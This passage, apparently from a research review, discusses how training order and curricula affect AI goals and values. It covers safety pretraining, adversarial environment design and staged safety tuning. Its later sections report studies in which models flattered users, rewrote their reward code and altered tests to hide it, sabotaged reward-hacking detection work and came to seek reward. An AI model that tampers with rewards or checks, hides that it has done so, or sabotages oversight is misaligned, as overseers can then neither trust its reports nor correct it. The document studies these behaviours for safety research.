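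In another experiment, the researchers saved three copies of a model during fine-tuning and trained each copy to imitate the others. In all 27 comparisons, later copies imitated earlier ones with lower error than earlier copies imitated later ones, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The copies were imitating different texts, so part of the gap may be due to the earlier copies' answers being easier to predict.

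### Starting safety lessons at different times

If pretraining influences a model this strongly, developers might put safety lessons into it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when to begin. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the danger while keeping useful information, and turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request. In one version of the experiment, they also scattered a marker through harmful text to label it as potentially unsafe.

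Some models received this material from the start of pretraining, some after 20% of it, some after 60%, and some never. Until the material was introduced, the models were trained only on safe text. The researchers tested two ways of generating answers. Ordinary decoding picks each token at random from the ten most likely. SafeBeam develops ten candidate answers at once and drops the half most likely to continue with the unsafe marker.

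| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on school mathematics | About 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
| Against automatically optimised jailbreaks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Introducing the safety material after 20% to 60% of pretraining often gave the most robust models under ordinary decoding. Models that never received it were the least safe straight after pretraining, even though they had read only safe text. Introducing it from the start usually made models easiest to steer with SafeBeam. It also let a probe separate safe from harmful text most clearly, especially when the training text included the marker, though this separation reflects an ability rather than a value.

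An earlier start also means more safety data. The model that began at 0% trained on the modified mixture for all 600 billion tokens, against 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%. Sam and colleagues reply that timing must matter too, because more safety data didn't consistently produce a safer model. That result shows that more isn't always better, but safety could still depend on quantity alone if a moderate amount works best. To separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, researchers would have to give every model the same amount of safety data in the same concentration and vary only when it arrives.

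The experiment is also a limited test of persistence because the safety lessons continued to the end of pretraining in every model that received them. The best evidence on what lasts comes from the later training on mathematics, which contained no safety lessons. After that training, under ordinary decoding, the best point to start the safety lessons was earlier than before, at 0% or 20% of the way through pretraining.

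### Good and bad examples, early and late

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to separating the effect of timing from that of quantity. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model was trained on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

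They then asked the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, a model designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time on questions related to the synthetic documents. Removing discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, and adding good examples reduced it to 9%. Bad examples raised it to 51%. On questions unrelated to the synthetic documents, good examples still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, but bad examples made no difference.

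The researchers gave all four models the same post-training, including about 150,000 safety examples. When they told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read good examples.

They also trained some models with the synthetic documents included only in midtraining, and others with them included only in an extra 1 billion tokens at the end. The table gives the share of misaligned choices each model made after post-training, without special instructions. The ordinary model's share fell from 44.7% before post-training to 34.9% after.

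| When the documents appeared | Good examples, before → after post-training | Bad examples, before → after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% → 13.2% | 50.8% → 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% → 24.2% | 67.2% → 44.6% |
| At the very end | 0.9% → 15.2% | 73.5% → 45.7% |

Adding good examples at the very end of training worked best when researchers tested the model immediately, but post-training then undid more of the effect. Spreading the examples throughout training preserved more of the effect and gave slightly better results after post-training. But the model trained this way saw about ten times as many synthetic documents, so its advantage may come from quantity. The models given the documents during midtraining or at the very end each received about 500 million tokens of them, and the later addition worked better. But the documents made up half of the text in the final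 stage and only about 1% in midtraining, so concentration may explain the difference.

Bad examples added late in training still had an effect after post-training, leaving the models worse than the ordinary one. The gap was smaller, about 47% against 41%, when the researchers told the models that they were AI assistants. But bad examples spread throughout training left a model better than the ordinary one after post-training. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, though they don't have a clear explanation.

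Other effects lasted less well. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on tests of traits such as narcissism. Fiction about loyal AI companions, which resembles the stories that supporters of model raising recommend, was much less effective than documents about specific choices.

These measurements come from single training runs of models too weak to carry out complicated plans, and they cover value-like choices on multiple-choice questions. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning on tasks, which is now a major part of how developers train their strongest models.

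### Which values survive reinforcement learning

Results with reinforcement learning are mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews recent experiments in which developers used documents to teach models values during midtraining. In one, better behaviour on agent tasks persisted through later reinforcement learning. In another, the effects tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason. In others, the effects were weaker when models had to resist pressure.

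Two values taught in the same way can also differ in how well they persist. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave models a character that included preferences for cheese and for American options. They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning that didn't reward the opposite preferences. In one such comparison, the models still chose cheese in 90.0% to 99.7% of tests, while the preference for America ended between 18.8% and 89.0%. After ordinary coding training, the preference for America was 59.5% in models that had learned their character as assigned rules and 77.0% in models whose rules came with underlying values.

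The preference for America may have faded because answers that expressed it happened to receive lower rewards, as in the toy experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, but researchers haven't shown this. The difference is still a reason not to treat one harmless preference as a stand-in for all the values a developer wants to keep.

Abilities may be easier to carry over. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a model whose midtraining gave it a lead of about two percentage points on a software test, which it kept through the first 20 steps of reinforcement learning. However, the researchers ran the comparison only once, and 20 steps is very few.

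### Telling a removed drive from a suppressed one

When an unwanted behaviour disappears, the tendency behind it may only be inactive, like the Alice character in the model that settled on Bob. No single test is accepted, but researchers can look for a hidden tendency in several ways.

Developers can check whether early values persist by testing a model in different settings. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research on models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. Further fine-tuning corrected their behaviour in chat-like settings, but not in others. A developer who tested such a model only in conversation would wrongly conclude that the problem had gone.

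Researchers can also continue training on harmless material and see whether the old behaviour returns. *Alignment Pretraining* did this with about 729 million tokens of Python tasks and multiple-choice questions. If post-training had only covered up the original models' tendencies, the extra training might have exposed them. Misalignment generally stayed near its level at the end of post-training. This result goes against the spring theory, at least for this kind of training.

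By contrast, fine-tuning the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations made all of them broadly misaligned, including the one that had read good examples. This doesn't prove that a hidden tendency had survived, because the fine-tuning could have created a new one. The model that had read very little about AI became misaligned too.

Comparing how fast models relearn a behaviour could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose trainers have stopped one mouse from hoarding cheese, while another mouse with the same skills has never hoarded. They then reward both for hoarding. If the first mouse starts again after 10 rewards and the second needs 1,000, some trace of the old habit probably remained. Ji and colleagues observed a rapid loss of safety that may have a similar cause, but they had no comparison model that had never learned the unsafe behaviour.

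Even a trace of early learning may be only a skill, rather than a drive. The first mouse might relearn quickly because it remembers where to store cheese, without having wanted to hoard in the meantime. To detect a surviving drive, researchers would have to find behaviour that the drive still influences, or activate a suspected mechanism inside the network and see whether the mouse seeks out cheese to hoard. Laskin and colleagues didn't run these tests on their robots, so their results can't show whether task training removed the robots' earlier curiosity, suppressed it or left it unchanged.

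### Persistence protects good and bad values alike

Developers can make some lessons last by having an AI keep rehearsing them. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes small networks that learned rules of conduct from people and then trained in an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. At first, they broke the rules less than 1% of the time. Without rehearsal, they broke the rules more than 99% of the time after at most five more encounters with each situation. In another test, a network that kept training on all its past experience kept following the rules almost every time.

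But rehearsal preserves whatever the earlier training taught, including bad behavior. In another comparison, a network had learned to break the rules about 13% of the time in some situations, and with full rehearsal it still broke them about 12% of the time at the end.

The same is true of the other ways to make a value last. PPO's penalty preserved a model's stance on immigration whether the new data supported or opposed it. It would preserve an opinion the model picked up by accident from Alpaca as firmly as one that developers had chosen. So critics who worry that early motives will become hard to change and supporters who want good values to last are concerned with the same property.

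## Whether a designed curriculum corrects goals or spreads bad ones

If training can preserve a bad goal as firmly as a good one, trainers need a way to remove the bad one before it becomes fixed. The best evidence that a curriculum can do this comes from another experiment with the mouse, in which an opponent trains it by repeatedly moving the cheese.

### An opponent that looks for regret

Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent on levels drawn from a fixed mix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this with training in which a second program, the adversary, chooses the levels. Their agent is a mouse in a maze, and the adversary looks for mazes where the mouse's regret is high, meaning that it earns much less reward than it could.

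Suppose the mouse always goes to the corner. When the cheese is in the corner, the mouse earns 0.9, the same as the best mouse would, so its regret is zero. When the cheese is on the far side of the maze, the mouse earns nothing and the best mouse would earn 0.8, so its regret is 0.8. The adversary therefore keeps choosing mazes with the cheese far from the corner until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Regret in those mazes then falls, and the adversary moves on to the mazes where regret is now highest.

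The adversary needs no information about the corner because it only compares two scores, whereas an inspector who moves the cheese by hand must first suspect that the corner matters. The adversary would respond in the same way if the mouse were following yellow objects or avoiding long corridors, as long as the habit lost reward in some maze.

This approach is called unsupervised environment design. Researchers developed it to help agents learn faster and handle harder levels, and using it to correct goals is newer. The curriculum adapts to the learner but has no fixed phases, and nobody pauses between levels to check what goal the mouse has learned.

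### Two theorems about wrong goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can accept a corner-seeker and that ideal adversarial training can't. In both theorems, V(π; Λ) is the true reward that policy π expects when its levels come from the mix Λ, and total reward always lies between 0 and 1. Four numbers describe the situation:

- α is the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal.
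- β is the share of such levels after deployment, which is larger than α.
- C is the margin of lost true reward that makes a level count as distinguishing.
- ε is the shortfall that training tolerates, since real training rarely finds the very best policy.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward on a fixed mix. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and satisfies both

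V(π; training) ≥ best possible − ε

V(π; deployment) < best possible − βC

Suppose distinguishing mazes make up 1% of training and the tolerated shortfall is 2%, so α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. A perfect corner-seeker loses nothing in 99% of the mazes and at most 1 in each of the others. Its average loss is at most 0.01, so it can pass training. If 90% of mazes are distinguishing after deployment and C is 0.5, some corner-seeker that passed training will lose more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average there. The theorem shows that this can happen, but whether it does depends on which acceptable policies the network tends to learn.

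The second theorem concerns minimax expected regret, which judges a policy by its regret on the worst mix of levels an adversary could choose. Any policy within ε of the best by this standard satisfies, for every mix Λ,

V(π; Λ) ≥ best possible − ε

A mouse that can see the whole maze could in principle behave perfectly in every maze, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 in any maze. The corner-seeker's regret is more than 0.5 in the distinguishing mazes, and the adversary can choose only those, so the corner-seeker fails. This would be true whether those mazes were 1% of the original mix, as they were here, or one in a million.

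The guarantee weakens if the adversary finds only some of the worst levels, and it must allow for unavoidable mistakes if the mouse can't see the whole maze. It also covers only levels the adversary can present. A developer can rearrange a simulated maze at will, but would find it much harder to present a model with a convincing chance to seize a power station.

### What happened in the grid worlds

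Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small environments and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The baseline was domain randomisation, which draws levels at random from the fixed mix. They tested the trained agents only on distinguishing levels.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels the baseline needed |
|---|---|---|---|
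| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the third environment, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent with the wrong goal kept gathering keys it couldn't use.

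The adversarial methods needed fewer distinguishing levels in most cases. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all of them produced agents that sought the cheese if 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with even fewer. The simpler adversary stored the highest-regret levels and replayed them. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also made small random changes to stored levels. When ACCEL used each level's exact best possible score, it was robust in all three environments, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

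When the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary had none to replay. ACCEL could then correct the goal only if its changes could create such levels, such as by moving the cheese out of the corner. The researchers deliberately ruled out such changes in the main experiments.

Some corrections were also partial. The researchers tested one trained mouse from each method in a maze, keeping the walls and starting point fixed and placing the cheese in 122 different positions. Stronger methods, and larger shares of distinguishing levels, produced mice that reached the cheese in more of those positions. A mouse can therefore seem corrected when the cheese is in most parts of a maze and still miss it in others.

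These experiments, which compare a curriculum with ordinary training for the same number of steps, support the claim that a curriculum can change a goal. But they don't show that the order of the levels mattered, because the adversary also changed the mix of levels, and the baseline did well too once a tenth of its levels were distinguishing. To separate the two effects, researchers could record every level the adversary chose, shuffle the list and train a new mouse on it. If that mouse also sought the cheese, the adversary would have helped by finding the right levels, and trainers could present them in any order.

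### The adversary has to guess the best score

Outside small mazes, nobody knows the best possible score, so the adversary has to estimate it. One common estimate is the highest score that any version of the agent has achieved in that level. If the mouse has never found the cheese in a maze, its best and latest scores there are both zero, so estimated regret is zero, although the true figure might be 0.8. The method can therefore miss a wrong goal if the mouse has pursued it so consistently that it has never reached the cheese.

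Something like this seems to have happened with the keys and chests, where an agent was unlikely to do well by chance in a distinguishing level. ACCEL with the estimated score did worse there than the baseline with no adversary.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found a related problem in simulated robot navigation. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved, and compared two standard estimates of regret with the robot's success rate. One estimate rose slightly with success, and the other was so noisy that it gave high priority to many levels the robot had already mastered. Regret worked well where the researchers could calculate it exactly, so the problem was the estimates.

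Their alternative is to train on levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. If p is the success rate, they score each level by its learnability:

p × (1 − p)

A level that the robot solves half the time scores 0.25, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. This simple rule beat the existing methods in all four test domains.

But the rule has an obvious weakness when the aim is to correct goals. A mouse that always heads for the corner never reaches the cheese when it is elsewhere, so p is 0 and those mazes rank alongside impossible ones. If the mouse reaches the cheese by accident one time in ten, the score rises to 0.09 and the maze has some chance of selection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody has studied how learnability-based selection affects goal misgeneralization. A curriculum that teaches skills faster could be worse at revealing which goals the AI uses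 those skills to pursue.

### Ordering safety lessons by difficulty

In a different test, on language models, the designers did impose stages. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, to train models to refuse harmful requests. Its method, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs from easy to hard for the model being trained.

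To measure difficulty, they let the untrained model answer each request and compared its answer with the two in the pair:

difficulty margin = similarity to the safe answer − similarity to the unsafe answer

A large positive margin means that the model already tends towards the safe answer, so the pair is easy. Training then has three stages, each covering a third of the pairs. Within a stage, the pool of available pairs grows according to

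c(t) = √[(1 − c₀²) × t/T + c₀²]

where c(t) is the share of the stage's pairs available at step t out of T, and c₀ is the share available at the start. If c₀ is 0.1, the model can draw on about half the pairs a quarter of the way through, and about 71% at the halfway point. Harder examples therefore arrive quickly at first and then more slowly.

Kumar and colleagues tested staged training on Llama, Qwen and Yi models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, whose built-in safety behaviour others had already removed. Averaged over the three families and three runs of each, the rate of harmful responses to unfamiliar kinds of request was 13.6 percentage points lower than with standard training. The success rate of five jailbreak methods was 16.5 points lower. The models kept their general abilities and almost never refused harmless requests. Staged training also matched the safety of standard training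 with a quarter less data.

The easy-to-hard order may not be the only cause of the improvement, part of which could come from a weaker constraint on how far the model moves from its starting point. The training method, DPO, keeps a model close to a reference model, much as PPO does. Staged-Competence replaces that reference after each stage with the newly trained model, so the model can drift further from where it started than a single fixed reference would encourage. The gap between the probabilities the model gave to safe and unsafe answers jumped at the stage boundaries, when the reference changed.

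The results also measure only behaviour. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful, which doesn't show why a model refused. A model might refuse to help build a weapon because it has learned to avoid contributing to harm, or because it recognises the kind of request that trainers penalise models for answering. A model that resists jailbreaks is less likely to be relying on the crudest pattern-matching, but it could still have either motive. Telling the two apart would require a task in which harm comes from an action nobody requested, such as deleting a colleague's files to finish on time.

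### When the lesson itself is wrong

Kumar and colleagues had to clean their data before arranging it into a curriculum. They had a model check 43,452 pairs of answers from one widely used safety dataset and found that 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe. The dataset's makers had marked the *safer* answer in each pair, which could still be harmful. In a second dataset, where the marks reflected helpfulness, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. An easy-to-hard curriculum built on the original pairs would have taught the model some wrong preferences, even if the pairs were carefully ordered.

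The regret theorem also relies on correct rewards, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may fail in exactly the rare levels that distinguish the goals.

With a faulty reward, the adversary could do harm. For example, a bug in one maze might give the full reward of 1 to a mouse that runs into a particular wall, while a mouse that fetches the cheese earns 0.8. The honest mouse then has a regret of 0.2 under the faulty reward, and once it has mastered the other mazes, that is the highest regret left. The adversary will therefore keep presenting the buggy maze until the mouse learns to run into the wall. In a programming task with no honest solution but an editable test, honest work might have a regret of 1, which would lead the adversary to choose that task first.

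### A curriculum that led to tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models on a series of tasks with deliberately exploitable rewards. A model first earned reward for agreeing with a user's politics, then for flattering a user, and later for altering a checklist to hide that it hadn't done the work. Finally, the researchers gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which it had never had in training.

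After the curriculum, the model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in 7 of these it also altered tests to hide this. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. The behavior was rare even after the curriculum, but nobody had rewarded the model for editing that code. Its willingness to exploit its instructions had spread from mild cases to a serious one.

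Retraining the models to stop the flattery they had learned early on made tampering less common but didn't eliminate it. By then, the models had already learned related habits in later stages. An overseer who saw the flattery before those stages began would have been better placed to intervene, but the experiment didn't test whether correcting it then would have prevented the tampering.

The figures compare a model that took the curriculum with one that didn't, so they show the effect of the tasks more than the effect of their order. They are still relevant to the proposal to start with dangerous training and finish with safer training, because they give a reason to doubt that a system's early misconduct would later disappear.

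### How reward hacking spreads

Later work found that bad behaviour can spread without a graded series of tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments that Anthropic had used, chosen for their known loopholes. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to deceive, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. Safety training with chat-like prompts corrected its behaviour in chat-like tests but not in some agent tasks.

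More recent experiments suggest that this spread depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* uses about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, training models on some exploits and testing them on others. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models readily began to use exploits left out of their training. Alibaba's Qwen models did so to a significant degree only when explicitly asked to cheat, and were slow to learn cheating through reinforcement learning. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit four other kinds of flaw, including one where the model evaluates itself and one where it can tamper with the reward.

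These results affect which system to study. A curriculum that looks safe on a family of models that doesn't carry a bad habit from task to task may not be safe on one that does.

### What has reduced the spread

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested three remedies: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied by including agent tasks as well as chat, and telling the model in its training prompts that exploiting the grader was acceptable in that setting. With the third remedy, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

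A likely explanation is that cheating then no longer meant defying the people in charge, so the model was less likely to learn that it was a system that defies them. If so, what a model learns from a stage depends on both how trainers describe the task and what they reward. The remedy doesn't stop the cheating, which developers still have to remove before they can rely on the model's work.

Monitors make mistakes, so penalising a model when a monitor detects cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead update only a separate set of weights when their monitor detects a hack, and delete those weights after training.

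This can also remove hacks that the monitor never caught, presumably because they share mechanisms with those it did catch. Hu and colleagues used small models and simple monitors, and the models still learned the intended task. On a small scale, their method discards a bad tendency and keeps the skill, as supporters of dangerous early training need. However, the researchers had to arrange to separate the two before training began, rather than removing motives from an ordinary trained model.

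Trainers can also reward good behaviour directly. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness and acceptance of correction, improves behaviour beyond the situations used in training. Those situations come from fields such as health, science and education. Compared with a baseline that used the same computing power, this training improved performance on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks. Good behaviour can therefore spread from one task to others, as cheating can. The benchmarks can't show whether the model has acquired those traits or has become better at recognising what graders reward.

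### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

That ambiguity may grow as training becomes more varied. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for separating the pressures that change how common a trait is during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked the framework on real training runs. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what will be rewarded and doing that.

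Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training updates, split evenly among the kinds of task. With 10 kinds, each gets 1,000 updates, which is plenty for the model to learn a habit that works only on that kind. With 1,000 kinds, each gets 10, which leaves little time for such a habit to form. A strategy that works on every kind can gain from all 10,000 updates in both cases.

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, varied training also favours reward-seeking. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it takes over. This threshold is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting rate would require multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

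Doing what the user intends is also a strategy that works across many tasks. When every reward is correct, it earns as much reward as reward-seeking does, and varied training should favour both over narrow habits. Reward-seeking earns more when graders make mistakes, because it can exploit them. It might also have an advantage if thinking about the grader helps a model find high-scoring answers sooner. The prediction is therefore most worrying for a curriculum with many kinds of task and many unreliable graders.

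The experimental evidence is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. Apollo Research reports that, in another part of that work, an open-weight model trained to hack rewards shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86% on average, compared with 33% for the original model. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That study was a course project on one model. The o3 and Olmo runs also differed in many ways besides the variety of their tasks, so comparing them can't show whether variety explains the different results.

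Researchers could test the effect of task variety by holding the computing power, the graders and the total number of examples fixed, and changing only how many kinds of task the examples come from. They would then measure grader-following at the end of each run. A second set of runs could present the same tasks either in narrow phases or all mixed together, to test whether staging changes the result.

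### Broad curricula and the goals they can't expose

The prediction is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct goals through a broad curriculum. Varied training is the usual remedy for a narrow proxy. The adversary trains the mouse out of seeking the corner by putting the cheese everywhere, and the diamond plan swaps in sapphires and chairs for much the same purpose. Broader training makes narrow habits less useful, but it does not remove a general interest in reward.

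The regret theorem does not protect against a mouse that seeks whatever its trainers reward. Such a mouse will go to the cheese in every maze, so its regret is zero and the adversary has nothing to expose. It behaves differently from a true cheese-seeker only where the reward and the intended goal differ, and the theorem assumes that they never differ in the distinguishing levels. A perfect score under adversarial training is therefore good evidence that the mouse isn't seeking the corner, but it provides no evidence against reward-seeking.

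The absence of cheating would not be reassuring either. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes between reward hacking, which is unintended behaviour that earns high reward, and reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. A simple game agent that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, though it has no concept of reward. A language model that could fake a test result, but doesn't because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. A curriculum that catches more cheating could turn models that hack reward into models that seek it without hacking, and its designers would see only that cheating had decreased.

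Narrow phases would give local habits more time to form, making them easier for an inspector to recognise and trace to a source, and might also delay reward-seeking. But a developer who wants a general assistant has to broaden the training eventually, which would start the pressure towards general strategies. An inspector who tested the model before then would find habits like the mouse's corner-seeking, but could easily miss a tendency that the broad phase would strengthen. Overseers would need to repeat their tests during the broad phase, including tests in which following the grader and following the user lead to different actions.

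### What curricula cost

Sullivan (2025) notes in *Applying Policy Gradient Methods to Open-Ended Domains* that major projects on StarCraft 2, Dota 2, Minecraft and Gran Turismo all used curricula to train their agents more efficiently. He adds that researchers have rarely studied curricula systematically outside toy environments, so it is hard to predict how a new one will affect performance.

Curricula have produced modest gains in language-model pretraining. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, found that starting with easier text let models reach the baseline's performance in 18% to 45% fewer steps early and midway through training. Using the curriculum only as a warm-up before randomly ordered text gave lasting improvements of up to 3.5%.

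Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, explain why earlier attempts often disappointed. Developers usually make each update smaller as training goes on, so if they save the best text for last, the model learns least from it. Shrinking the updates less and averaging the last few checkpoints raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over random order in models with 1.5 billion parameters. The larger effect in *A helps B while B hurts A* was for one target task and one pair of data sources.

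Developers did not choose any of these orders to make goals easier to inspect. An overseer might want to teach values early, hold back material about AI testing, and limit each phase to a few kinds of task. The most efficient order might put the best material near the end and mix everything else. If the two orders conflict, choosing the overseer's order gives up the performance that the efficient order would have gained, in addition to any loss compared with random order.

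Adaptive curricula also use computing power to choose their levels. In Rutherford and colleagues' navigation tests, the version of level replay that trains only on selected levels needed twice as many interactions with the simulator as it would without selection, and took 80% longer than their simpler method. The corresponding version of ACCEL used three times as many interactions and took about twice as long. This adds little computation for a mouse in a maze, but it could use up much of the computing budget for an agent that takes hours on each attempt at a task.

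Five scheduled stops of three days each would make a 90-day run about 17% longer. The developer could use the idle hardware for something else, so the waste might be small, but a competitor might release its model first. OpenAI accepted a delay of about that size, but only after the Hugging Face break-in.

Developers should be much more willing to adopt some forms of staging than others. Staged-Competence used the same number of training steps as the baseline for two of its three model families, kept general ability intact and made the models safer, so a developer could adopt it for those results alone. Developers could also inspect goals at the end of existing training stages, such as pretraining, without reordering any data. Under a stricter plan, with weaker early models and phases that wait for approval, they would give up time and perhaps performance for a benefit that no experiment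 has yet measured. Few are likely to accept that unless customers, insurers or governments require it of their competitors too.
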